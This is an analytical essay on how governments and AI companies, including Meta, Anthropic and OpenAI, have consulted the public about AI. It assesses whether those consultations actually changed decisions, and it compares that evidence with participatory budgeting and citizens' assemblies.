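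The lab ran the poll to inform AI regulation in general, when most states had introduced AI bills and there was little federal legislation. The lab mentions no legislature or agency that had asked for the results or promised to respond. Colorado's legislature had already postponed the law once, in August 2025, after strong pressure from industry. Even if later changes to the law matched what participants wanted, the poll would be only one of several possible causes.

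### The British consultation on copyright

Open consultations on AI have drawn far more people. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the UK government asked for views on whether AI developers should need permission to train models on copyrighted work. It set out four options and said it preferred an exception to copyright that would let developers use any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out.

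More than 11,500 responses came in. In December 2025 the government published the split among people who had used the online form:

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Exception with an opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Broad exception with no opt-out | 0.5% |

These figures are nearly useless as an estimate of British public opinion. Musicians, writers, photographers and publishers had a direct stake in the outcome and organised a large campaign, while most people who might benefit from cheaper or better AI systems had little reason to reply.

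Yet ministers distanced themselves from the opt-out during 2025, and in March 2026 the government said that it no longer had a preferred option. Respondents had helped to stop the plan, but the government didn't adopt the option that 88% had chosen.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the consultation. Over the same period, more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest, newspapers ran a joint campaign, and the House of Lords repeatedly defeated the government over AI and copyright during the passage of a data bill. Those who responded to the consultation largely represented the same interests that were lobbying elsewhere. The consultation probably mattered mainly because it set out a plan early enough for opponents to organise against it, and then produced a number that ministers found awkward to defend, but I would not give it most of the credit.

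Because of the skew, the 88% shouldn't be read as a vote, but the response still has value. Creators know how they license their work and whether an opt-out would be practical for someone with thousands of images online, and officials can check such claims.

### Canada's 30-day sprint

Canada's government consulted the public earlier, before it had a plan. In October 2025 it gave people a month to comment on a new national AI strategy, and at the same time appointed a task force to collect ideas from experts and industry. More than 11,000 people and organisations responded, or about one for every 3,700 Canadians. Officials used AI models to help sort the answers and published a summary in early 2026.

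Civil society groups and academics objected that a month was too short and that the task force leaned towards industry. A short deadline tends to favour organisations that already have a position.

Most of the questions were about how Canada should do something, such as keep its lead in research or get more businesses to use AI. Such questions are useful for collecting ideas, but they make the influence of the answers very hard to trace. In Britain, anyone could compare the government's preferred option before and after the consultation. Canada's government gave no preferred option, and with thousands of answers on many themes, it could cite some of them in support of almost any strategy.

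### When the government that asks also decides

In Snohomish and Britain, the government that consulted citizens had the power to act on their advice. That should be an advantage over the Swiss and Colorado exercises, where no recipient had a duty to reply. But a government can have more than one decision-maker. In Snohomish, the council asked for the advice, while the executive runs the departments that use AI and kept its staff away from the assembly. Mead admitted that most elected officials, himself included, had little idea how government was using AI. An assembly may be most useful to a council in that position, because it gives members a reason to demand information from their own administration.

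A government with the power to decide also has reasons to ask a narrower question. A county that already uses AI would rather ask how to use it well than whether to use it, and a government with a preferred option has a reason to present the alternatives as less workable. Citizens can resist this, as those who wrote the environmental appendix did, but they have to work against the process.

The British consultation had by far the most skewed participants of these cases, yet it is the only one followed by a clear change of position. The Snohomish assembly's organisers made a serious effort to recruit members who resembled the county's population, but the assembly has yet to change a documented decision. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the council has had much less time to respond. Still, the difference is consistent with the French climate convention, where organised resistance did much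 to decide which proposals survived. British creators could put pressure on ministers through parliament and the press, while the 29 Snohomish residents had no similar leverage after their three weekends together.

Snohomish could still provide better evidence than most assemblies have. The members saw a list of the tools in use in May 2026, so outsiders could check whether the county later dropped or restricted any of them. If the council also stated in its replies what it had already planned, outsiders could tell which recommendations changed its plans and which matched them.

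## AI companies that consulted the public

In Snohomish County, one branch of government asked for advice and another ran the AI systems. A company that consults people about its own product does both. It also picks the question and decides what to do with the answer, so it can follow good advice quickly if it wants to. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has the longest record of such consultations. It first let its users vote and later turned to mini-publics.

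### Facebook's user votes

In April 2009, Facebook asked its users to choose between its old terms of use and a new version. Under the rules at the time, a proposed change went to a vote if it drew more than 7,000 substantive comments (DW, *Facebook to end user vote*, 2012). The result bound the company only if more than 30% of active users took part. Facebook held two more votes, both in 2012. *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (ABC News, 2009) and *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Benton Institute) report the results of the first two votes, and *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) announced the third.

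| Vote | Votes received | Share of users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | over 600,000 | about 0.3% | 74% for the new terms | Adopted the new terms |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | under 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old terms | Adopted the new terms |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | under 0.07% | 88% for keeping the old terms | Adopted the new terms, which ended the votes |

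Facebook got its way in both 2009 and 2012. Voters agreed with the company in 2009, and it said it would ignore the 30% threshold and treat the result as valid (*Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did*, Los Angeles Times, 2009). It applied the threshold in 2012, when voters disagreed with it.

The two results from 2012 were poor evidence of what users in general wanted. AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, urged people to vote no before the December vote. People who didn't mind the changes had little reason to vote. Facebook's complaint that its rules rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality was also reasonable, since 7,000 comments were enough to trigger a vote among a billion people.

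Facebook had chosen a threshold it was unlikely to reach. By December 2012, a binding result needed votes from 30% of users, or about 300 million votes, roughly 450 times as many as it received. Even Paris gets only about 6.5% of residents to vote on its participatory budget. Facebook's ballots were also hard to understand, and the Los Angeles Times estimated that it took an hour to work out how the two sets of terms differed in 2009. Facebook's general counsel said after the 2009 vote that the company would lower the threshold, according to IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but it had not changed three years later. By then, researchers had called the process "democracy theatre".

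The written comments seem to have had slightly more effect than the votes. Schrage credits the comments, along with talks with regulators, for clearer language on privacy controls and on how Facebook shares data with its affiliates.

Facebook would have learned more about its users' wishes by asking a random sample of a few thousand of them than it did from any of these votes. Ten years later, the company adopted a roughly similar approach, but the people it now consults can only advise.

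### Meta's Community Forums

By 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews these projects. The largest is Meta's programme of Community Forums. Since a small pilot in 2022, Meta has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs the forums as online deliberative polls.

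| Forum | Subject | People | Countries | Effect that Meta reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Misleading posts about climate change | 257 | 5 | "Helped inform" its approach |
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in virtual worlds | 6,488 | 32 | A mute tool |
| October 2023 | Principles for AI chatbots | 1,545 | 4 | User notifications, policy on chatbot memory, a neutral default |
| October 2024 | Personalised AI agents | 887 | 5 | None named |
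| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | 550 | 2 | None named; product teams receive briefings |

Meta chooses the subjects of its consultations, looking for questions that are significant, difficult and broad. It considers a question broad if the answer should affect a whole category of governance, "not just a single product". That rules out most AI deployment decisions, such as whether to release a particular model or switch on a particular feature. The breadth of the questions also makes the public's influence hard to trace, as in Canada's consultation on its AI strategy.

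Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation* describes an early example of public consultation, a pilot that asked Facebook users how the company should treat misleading climate posts that contain no false claim fact-checkers could refute. Meta (2022) said the results had helped inform its approach but did not say what it had done differently.

Mute assist is the only product change listed on Meta's overview page, which was updated in June 2026. The tool detects speech automatically, and people who build public spaces on Horizon, Meta's virtual-reality platform, can add it to those spaces. Meta writes that its forum on harassment "played a direct role" in this change, a more definite claim than it makes for its other forums. However, Meta also says it designed that forum around closed virtual spaces, whereas mute assist works in public ones. Participants' general concern about harassment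 may well have carried over to public spaces, but the tool doesn't look like a direct answer to the question they discussed.

### What changed after the chatbot forum

The 2023 forum is the most relevant to AI deployment because it dealt with how chatbots should behave by default. Over one weekend, participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals, such as whether a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot, use emotional cues or serve as a romantic partner.

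Six months later, the company had little to report. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) mentioned only that teams were reviewing the findings, which could help them plan future work. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, in a version updated in March 2026, goes much further and credits the forum with shaping some of the company's most basic design choices. It lists three effects:

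- Participants wanted to know what data a chatbot was using, and this guided features such as user notifications.
- They agreed overwhelmingly that chatbots should draw on past conversations as long as users know about it, and this informed the company's strategy on memory.
- The forum helped a team of designers and product experts decide that AI agents should start with a more neutral manner.

The neutral default is probably the best example of the forum influencing a decision, because Meta describes a choice that a particular team faced and says that the forum helped to settle it. But Meta doesn't name the product, give a date or say what the team had been planning. The forum's effect on chatbot memory is less convincing, because a company that sells personalised products had good reasons to build chatbots that remember their users and would probably have done so anyway. Participants approved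 of memory on the condition that users knew about it, and that condition may have mattered more than their approval.

Nearly two years after the forum, Siu (2025), an organiser of these polls and associate director of the Stanford lab, was still critical of how companies set such rules. Siu's article, *Let the Public Govern AI*, calls press reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines "a stark reminder" that a small group often decides AI models' behaviour behind closed doors. It praises Meta's forums but concludes that voluntary experiments aren't enough.

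The 2024 forum covered the same subject with participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They again supported memory with transparency and user controls, and they preferred agents adapted to their own culture over standard ones. They also favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues. This last result appears in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* but not in Meta's own summary.

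Those results came with promises that Meta would publish more about how it was using the findings, and that the lab would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them how the company had responded. Meta has partly kept its promise. The page on the 2023 forum now lists effects, but *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, describes only what participants thought and calls it "a helpful perspective".

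### Glasses that record other people

The wearables forum shows how much the wording of the options can matter. Participants considered three ways in which AI glasses might record what is around them. The results for the American participants come from Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026):

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide by themselves what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% |
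| The glasses work out what to capture but ask the wearer first | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| The wearer controls when the glasses process and capture anything | 72.5% | 85.5% |

All three are written from the wearer's point of view and give no say to the person in front of the glasses, who may have the most to lose and hasn't bought anything from Meta. Participants themselves worried about recording people who might not want it, and many said wearers should ask for consent in shared spaces.

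Among the Americans, 67.9% supported letting individuals decide how to use the glasses in public, guided by social norms. But 64.5% opposed having no rules, up from 47.9% before the discussion, and 63.2% opposed letting companies decide. They were split on government, with 38.9% in favour and 46.4% against. These answers suggest that people wanted some rules but didn't trust either companies or government to write them. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports that Americans "consistently favored individual agency" and leaves out the opposition to having no rules. Participants in India slightly preferred that governments decide.

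Some of the apparent changes of mind also seem to come from people who previously had no opinion. Support for leaving public use to individuals rose by 8.7 percentage points, but the share with no opinion fell by 9.0 points and the average rating didn't change significantly. Support for government rules followed the same pattern. In both cases, the new opinions seem to have been spread across the scale. The clearest real shifts were against glasses that capture things automatically, against having no rules, and towards letting workplaces and schools set their own rules.

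### Do participants trust the company more?

Meta may gain from a forum even if the company changes nothing in response. In its forums on AI from 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who said that AI had a positive effect on their lives rose in all nine countries, by between 1.1 and 11.8 percentage points. These figures don't subtract the control group's changes, so the forums may not have caused all of the increase. In the United States, the increase didn't make up for a wider decline. The share there was 49.8% before the 2023 forum, compared with 38.2% before the 2025 forum and 47.2% after it.

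*Rebuilding Trust?*, by Kim, Dale and Tsoir, uses Meta's 2023 forum to study whether deliberation affects trust in other people and in Meta, comparing changes among participants with those in a control group. It describes earlier research on mini-publics and trust as mixed. The design suits measuring the effect on participants, but a rise in their trust would be weak evidence about trust among the wider public, most of whom have probably never heard of the forum. It also would not show that Meta acted on the results. If anything, a company that can gain trust just by holding a forum has less reason to act on what participants say.

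### The Industry-Wide Forum

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal together for a deliberative poll on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the most capable models, did not take part. The agenda came from questions the industry was already considering, according to the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Outside academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance.

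The 503 participants, from the United States and India, were happy for agents to do repetitive and low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and they preferred an agent that asks about their cultural norms to one that guesses them from their location or language.

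These are sensible views, but no company has publicly tied a change in its products to them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the findings but no decisions. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Cohere's chief AI officer is quoted as saying that the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". This means that the public agreed with what Cohere was already doing, which may be true but doesn't show that the results changed any decision.

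The lab announced a second forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider agenda.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further in 2023 by training a model on the public's answers. The company trains its models partly with a constitution, a written set of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own responses. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution, and the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans to help write another.

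Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike, so organisers can look for statements that every group supports. Participants could not reply to statements and received no briefing comparable to those given in mini-publics, so the exercise was closer to an open-ended survey than to a deliberation.

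Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a public constitution. About half of its content overlapped with the company's own constitution, and it put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The company then trained a small model on each constitution. The two models scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

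This showed that it was technically possible for a developer to train a working model on principles from the public. The exercise had only a small effect on Anthropic's products, given that 1,000 people took part. In March 2024, the company added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited the public exercise for it. This is still a clearer case of uptake than most of Meta's, because Anthropic identified the principle, its source and the models it applied to.

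### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how it intends its models to behave. In 2023, the company funded outside experiments with deliberative processes. Its call for applications described them as a complement to government regulation and not a substitute, according to Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes*. In 2025, OpenAI ran its own consultation, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries compared model responses. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the process and what the company did with their answers.

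OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 of them, ranked four possible responses to each, and gave reasons. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. They differed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

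The 80% figure is easy to over-interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, as seems likely, random rankings would agree half the time. Four responses make six pairs, so 80% agreement would mean that a typical person and the model disagreed on slightly more than one of the six pairs. The figure also measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI concedes that the Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training rather than the Spec.

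OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. Neither method included asking participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

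OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Many proposals only clarified wording that was already consistent with the company's principles. OpenAI was least likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority, which users and business customers can't override.

OpenAI collected quick individual preferences, then set some of them aside because people hadn't thought about the wider consequences. It was most reluctant to act on preferences about political and sexual content, two of the areas where participants had disagreed with the Spec most. Someone who judges a single persuasive political message can't see the risk of a million messages, each tailored to its reader, and participants who approved of erotica had not considered children's safety. These are serious concerns, but they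 reflect gaps in what OpenAI told and asked participants. A properly briefed mini-public could have weighed both risks.

Even so, this is the best-documented consultation by an AI developer so far. OpenAI released the data and explained why it refused some proposals, and the document it was changing is public, so anyone can compare versions. Changing the text doesn't immediately change a model's behaviour, though. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave up to about three months ahead, and training can lag behind it.

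According to the same article, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from across the company gives final approval. Public feedback is one input, alongside internal testing, safety policy and new products. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the whole document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation among them. Finding out whether the changes from 2025 survived will require tracing them through that rewrite.

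### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a consultation that doesn't belong to any one company and combines survey questions with AI-assisted discussion. The project held six rounds in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries, according to its *Democracy and AI*. One round, on AI agents, was part of a partnership with the Industry-Wide Forum, according to the project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

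The repeated rounds could show how opinion changes as AI spreads, which a single forum can't do. Of the participants, 58% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and 28% thought an AI system should override established rules if it calculated that this would lead to a better outcome. But participants had agreed to join an online, AI-assisted discussion about AI. Given the "AI penalty" among people who worry about AI, the true figures may be lower.

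The organisation reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It also runs Weval, a platform that turns public priorities into tests for AI models. It says these tests influenced how developers tuned and released models in 2025, but doesn't identify the models or the decisions. Its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft Research and Mistral, and its funders include Google's charitable arm. These links probably make the companies more willing to listen to it, but they are also a reason to want independent confirmation of its claims.

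The public might have more influence by helping to create tests than by making recommendations, which developers can ignore. One project, in which about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias in AI, produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria. Anyone can run the prompts on a developer's next model and publish the score.

### What "representative" means

Nearly all of these organisations describe their participants as representative or diverse, but they mean different things by it.

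| Consultation | Who could take part | Basis for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2023 forum | Members of YouGov's opt-in survey panels | Weights for age, gender and education, and for race in the US |
| Anthropic's constitution | Americans with some familiarity with AI | Balance on traits such as age, gender, income and region |
| OpenAI's survey | People in 19 countries who could read English | A wide spread of backgrounds; no claim to match any population |
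| Global Dialogues | People in over 70 countries | Stratified sampling, meaning targets for different groups |

None of these consultations chose its participants by civic lottery. Meta's 2023 forum is the easiest to examine because *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the numbers at each stage of recruitment. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its panels, and 5,476 (34%) were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the rest as a control group. Of those invited, 1,545 (39%) took part. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 13% of those interviewed would have taken part if invited.

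That rate of about 13% is higher than the 2% to 5% who typically accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly, but it counts only people who had already joined a survey panel. Nobody knows what share of the public would join one. If it were one person in 20, the overall rate would be about 0.65%.

Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to match each country's population on age, gender and education, and concluded that the results therefore apply to the general population. That conclusion is too strong, because the weighting doesn't adjust for experience with AI. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, which looks high for October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

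How much this matters depends on how far users and non-users of chatbots disagree. The resulting error is

error = (users' share of the sample − users' share of the population) × (users' support − non-users' support)

If users made up 60% of the sample but 30% of the population, and their support for a proposal was 10 percentage points higher than non-users', the forum would overstate public support by three points. Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users mostly held similar views and drew closer during the event, so the error is probably about this size or smaller on many questions. It would be larger where non-users were much more cautious, as they were about letting chatbots be offensive.

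However, chatbot use is only one trait, and the forum's control group can't reveal the others because its members had also said they were interested in taking part. If participants and controls hold similar opinions at the start, that shows the organisers divided the volunteers fairly, but not that volunteers think like everyone else.

OpenAI's language requirement probably excluded more people than Meta's recruitment did. Participants could write their reasons in their own language but had to read the prompts and responses in English. In Japan, Chile and Mexico, only a minority can do that comfortably, and they tend to be better educated and more exposed to American media, so their views on political or sexual content could easily differ from those of the wider population. OpenAI acknowledges this selection bias and describes the survey as an early experiment. Anthropic had a practical reason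 to ask for some familiarity with AI, since people who know nothing about chatbots may struggle to write rules for them. But a mini-public would teach such people rather than screen them out, and their views are the ones a developer is least likely to hear from its own customers.

A company could check for much of this bias at little cost. In Meta's case, almost 10,900 people answered YouGov's baseline survey but weren't interested in the forum. Comparing their views on AI with the volunteers' views, country by country, would show how much the two groups differed.

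## Whether the evidence from cities carries over to AI developers

Better recruitment would give an AI developer a more accurate picture of what people want, but it wouldn't make the developer act on it. Nearly all the evidence on when decision-makers act on public input comes from elected governments, and there is reason to doubt that it applies to companies. A city has a defined population, voters who can remove its leaders, a sum of money to hand over, a yearly budget, and decisions that are mostly local and reversible. A developer, by contrast, has users and bystanders worldwide, duties to shareholders, competitors, trade secrets, and products that can change before an assembly can meet.

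These differences undermine the comparison only if the features that cities have and AI developers lack are what make governments act on citizens' input. The evidence that they do is uneven.

| | City | AI developer | Evidence that it affects uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Residents of a fixed area | Users and affected people worldwide | None, only plausible |
| Punishment | Voters can remove politicians | Users can leave, bystanders can't | Plausible, but elections alone aren't enough |
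| Something to hand over | A fixed sum | Nothing comparable so far | The best available, though indirect |
| Repetition | Yearly budget | Occasional forums, usually on a new subject | Suggestive |
| Size of the choice | Mostly local and cheap | Often global | Fairly good for cost |
| Reversibility | Usually possible | Varies by type of decision | None |
| Rivals | Rarely matter | Several, in more than one country | None, only plausible |
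| Openness | Public accounts and minutes | Trade secrets | None, but secrecy hides any uptake |
| Speed | Budgets change yearly | Models change within months | None, only plausible |

### Which conditions matter

A defined population mainly helps organisers recruit a panel. An organiser in Paris can look up how many residents are under 30 and set a quota. For a chatbot, the organiser first has to decide whether the panel should resemble paying customers, all users or everyone the product affects. It is less clear whether a defined population affects what happens to the panel's advice. The six climate assemblies that Pfeffer and colleagues studied each had a clear national or city population to match, but only the French one changed many decisions. A company might find it easier to dismiss a panel when nobody can say whom it should represent, but no one has tested this.

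The same cases show that elections aren't enough to make governments act on the results of consultations, since all of these governments had to face voters. Brazilian mayors don't seem to have feared much punishment from voters for ending participatory budgeting, since even those who had used it and won re-election usually dropped it. Elections could still be necessary. To test that, researchers would have to compare governments with bodies that hold similar consultations but never face voters. Companies are the obvious candidates for this comparison, but they publish too little about their decisions.

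The evidence is stronger for giving citizens a fixed sum to allocate. Spanish municipalities were more likely to carry out proposals from participatory budgeting than from other processes, and Peruvian municipalities that put more money into participatory budgeting also did more for the poor. Neither comparison isolates the effect of participatory budgeting, because officials screen projects for feasibility before residents vote, and the Peruvian municipalities chose how much to commit.

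A developer doesn't have a city's population or electorate, but it could set aside a fixed share of its research money or computing time and let a panel divide it among safety projects. Google DeepMind's study had people divide an imaginary budget in much this way. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic asked the people they consulted for opinions but didn't give them a real budget to divide.

A yearly budgeting cycle lets residents come back and check whether the city did what it promised. Attendance in Porto Alegre grew once residents could see results, and long-running programmes in Brazil had larger effects, although better-funded cities were also more likely to keep the process. Meta has something like a cycle, having held a forum in most years since 2022. But each forum usually takes up a new subject with new participants, who have little reason to ask what Meta did with the previous group's answers.

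City projects are mostly small, and there is fairly good evidence that cost affects whether proposals are adopted, since Spanish municipalities rejected expensive ones more often than cheap ones. No study has looked at whether reversibility matters too, but developers can reverse some decisions more easily than cities can. A company can change a chatbot's default manner within days and change it back if users complain, whereas a city can't easily move a sewer. The company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) it has published for download. If reversibility does affect adoption, consultations on default behaviour should be more likely to change decisions than consultations on open releases.

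The duty to shareholders is probably the weakest argument against applying the evidence from cities to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh investors' returns against a stated public purpose, so company law should rarely stop them from following a panel's advice, though cost might, as it does in cities.

Secrecy is a bigger problem. A panel can't give useful advice on a product it knows nothing about, though members could sign confidentiality agreements. Outsiders also can't see what the company had planned before it consulted the panel. Pfeffer and colleagues could separate uptake from mere agreement because governments keep written records and some ministry officials were willing to talk. Nobody outside Meta has comparable access to its decisions, so it would be hard to prove that its forums had changed many of them, even if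 they had.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which presents a framework for judging how democratic AI decisions are, lists four challenges that make AI unusual: market incentives, geopolitical incentives, the chance to exploit differences between countries' laws, and the pace of change. The pace is a problem for long assemblies. OpenAI's Model Spec describes intended behaviour only about three months ahead, so a nine-month assembly like the French climate convention would report about six months too late.

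A deliberative poll takes a weekend. Six months after Meta's chatbot forum, however, the company could say only that its teams were reviewing the findings, so most of the delay came after the public had answered. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation may be a way to intentionally slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. Deliberation can do this only if someone can hold a release until the assembly has finished.

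### How different companies really are

Governments also pick the advice that suits them. Spanish municipalities mostly carried out proposals they already supported, and Berlin's government claimed far more uptake than its assembly had achieved. The gap between governments and companies may therefore be smaller than it looks, mainly because governments do badly. Nobody can measure the gap yet, because companies don't publish a full list of participants' requests with an answer to each.

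Companies also have to worry about their staff, customers, regulators and reputation. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international cooperation on the pace of AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed the idea of pacing but didn't help work out the details.

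A rival's public promise moved OpenAI faster than any consultation seems to have done, but such promises may not last. Tang (2026) argues in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that they can't replace international rules, because whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compares this with the ozone hole. Companies switched refrigerants only after a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, set an end date for the harmful ones.

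Customers are probably a weaker check. Tang suggests that until there are rules, people can use small models for everyday tasks and stay free to switch, much as some people bought ozone-friendly fridges before the ozone treaty. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues instead that people inside these companies' systems have "no exit and no voice". This is about right for a tenant whose landlord uses a chatbot to screen applications, but it is too strong for subscribers, who can cancel.

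Staff and customers can put pressure on a company whether or not it has consulted anyone. Five hundred people who meet for a weekend can't do much by themselves, so their findings need to reach someone with leverage, like the environmental groups that campaigned for the French convention's proposals. Even clear evidence of what the public wants may not be enough. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the Trump administration has still rejected a slowdown.

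If several companies hear the same answer from participants in a joint forum, it should be harder for any of them to say that acting on it would only help a rival. The main example so far is the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, and no company has publicly tied a product change to it. One reason may be that taking part doesn't commit the companies to joint action on what they hear.

AI companies may also take a legal risk if they act together on a forum's advice. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that the leading companies call antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. In September 2026, President Trump threatened them with the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. Late that month, their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary and "morally binding" agreement that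 seems to allow regular meetings on safety standards. The next morning, the Federal Trade Commission revealed that it was investigating several of the signatories. Companies that jointly delayed their releases on a forum's advice could not be sure whether the government would allow it or punish them.

Sending the advice to a regulator instead would deal with several problems. A regulator can demand documents, and its rules bind every company in the market, including those that skipped the forum. The evidence from governments would also apply much more directly, including the evidence that they take up little of the advice. This works only if the regulator has power and some willingness to use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers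 regulate themselves. But Austin points out that the brokers' system works only because a government agency oversees it, and no such agency oversees the AI version.

### Consultation as public relations

A company can gain from consulting people without changing anything, and critics suspect that this is often the purpose. *The Role of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Pek, Mena and Lyons, 2022) cites research which found that industries set up their own voluntary schemes mostly for public relations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* says that random selection and deliberation dominate thinking about AI and democracy and have inspired AI companies to fund studies. It criticises this agenda and argues for building lasting democratic publics instead. Whether a group lasts probably affects whether its recommendations are acted on. A company's panel breaks up when the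 company has finished with it, whereas the neighbourhood groups in Brazil were still there the following year.

Some of the evidence fits the suspicion that developers consult the public to improve their image, such as what Meta left out of its summary of the wearables forum. But a consultation held for that reason can still influence decisions. The publicity around the French convention probably helped President Macron at first, and it later made his promise harder to break.

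The forums' organizers can point to outside checks on their briefing materials and to the results that Stanford's lab publishes itself, including some that Meta's summaries omit.

Landemore offers another defence in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), arguing that the forums show what companies could do if they took public input seriously. She is a political theorist at Yale who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, so she has some stake in the answer. She says Anthropic's public constitution showed that public input can make a model less biased, and that Meta's forum on harassment showed that deliberation works on a large scale.

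She then criticises all three companies for stopping there. Anthropic wrote a new constitution in January 2026 with a small internal team, the model and a few outside experts, but no public input. OpenAI's programme funded ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and "never amounted to anything close" to what the company's reach could support. Siu, who helps organise Meta's forums, reached a similar conclusion about voluntary experiments.

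This defence is fair for a first pilot, but it gets weaker with each further forum, and Meta has now held five of its own. A company that wants to answer the charge could announce before a forum which decision is still open, what it plans to do if the public has no clear view, and when it will reply to each result. Announcing this would take little effort, but a company that consults people only for its image would have good reason to avoid it.

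### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

A single company can change its chatbot's manner, but it can't set the pace of frontier development alone. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for governing AI through randomly selected citizens. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues for a global citizens' assembly on the pace of development. It describes a race between AI companies inside a race between the governments in Washington and Beijing. The race between countries is the companies' best excuse, because "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument against binding rules in the United States.

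Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau, than to the prisoner's dilemma people often describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Rousseau's hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the rest.

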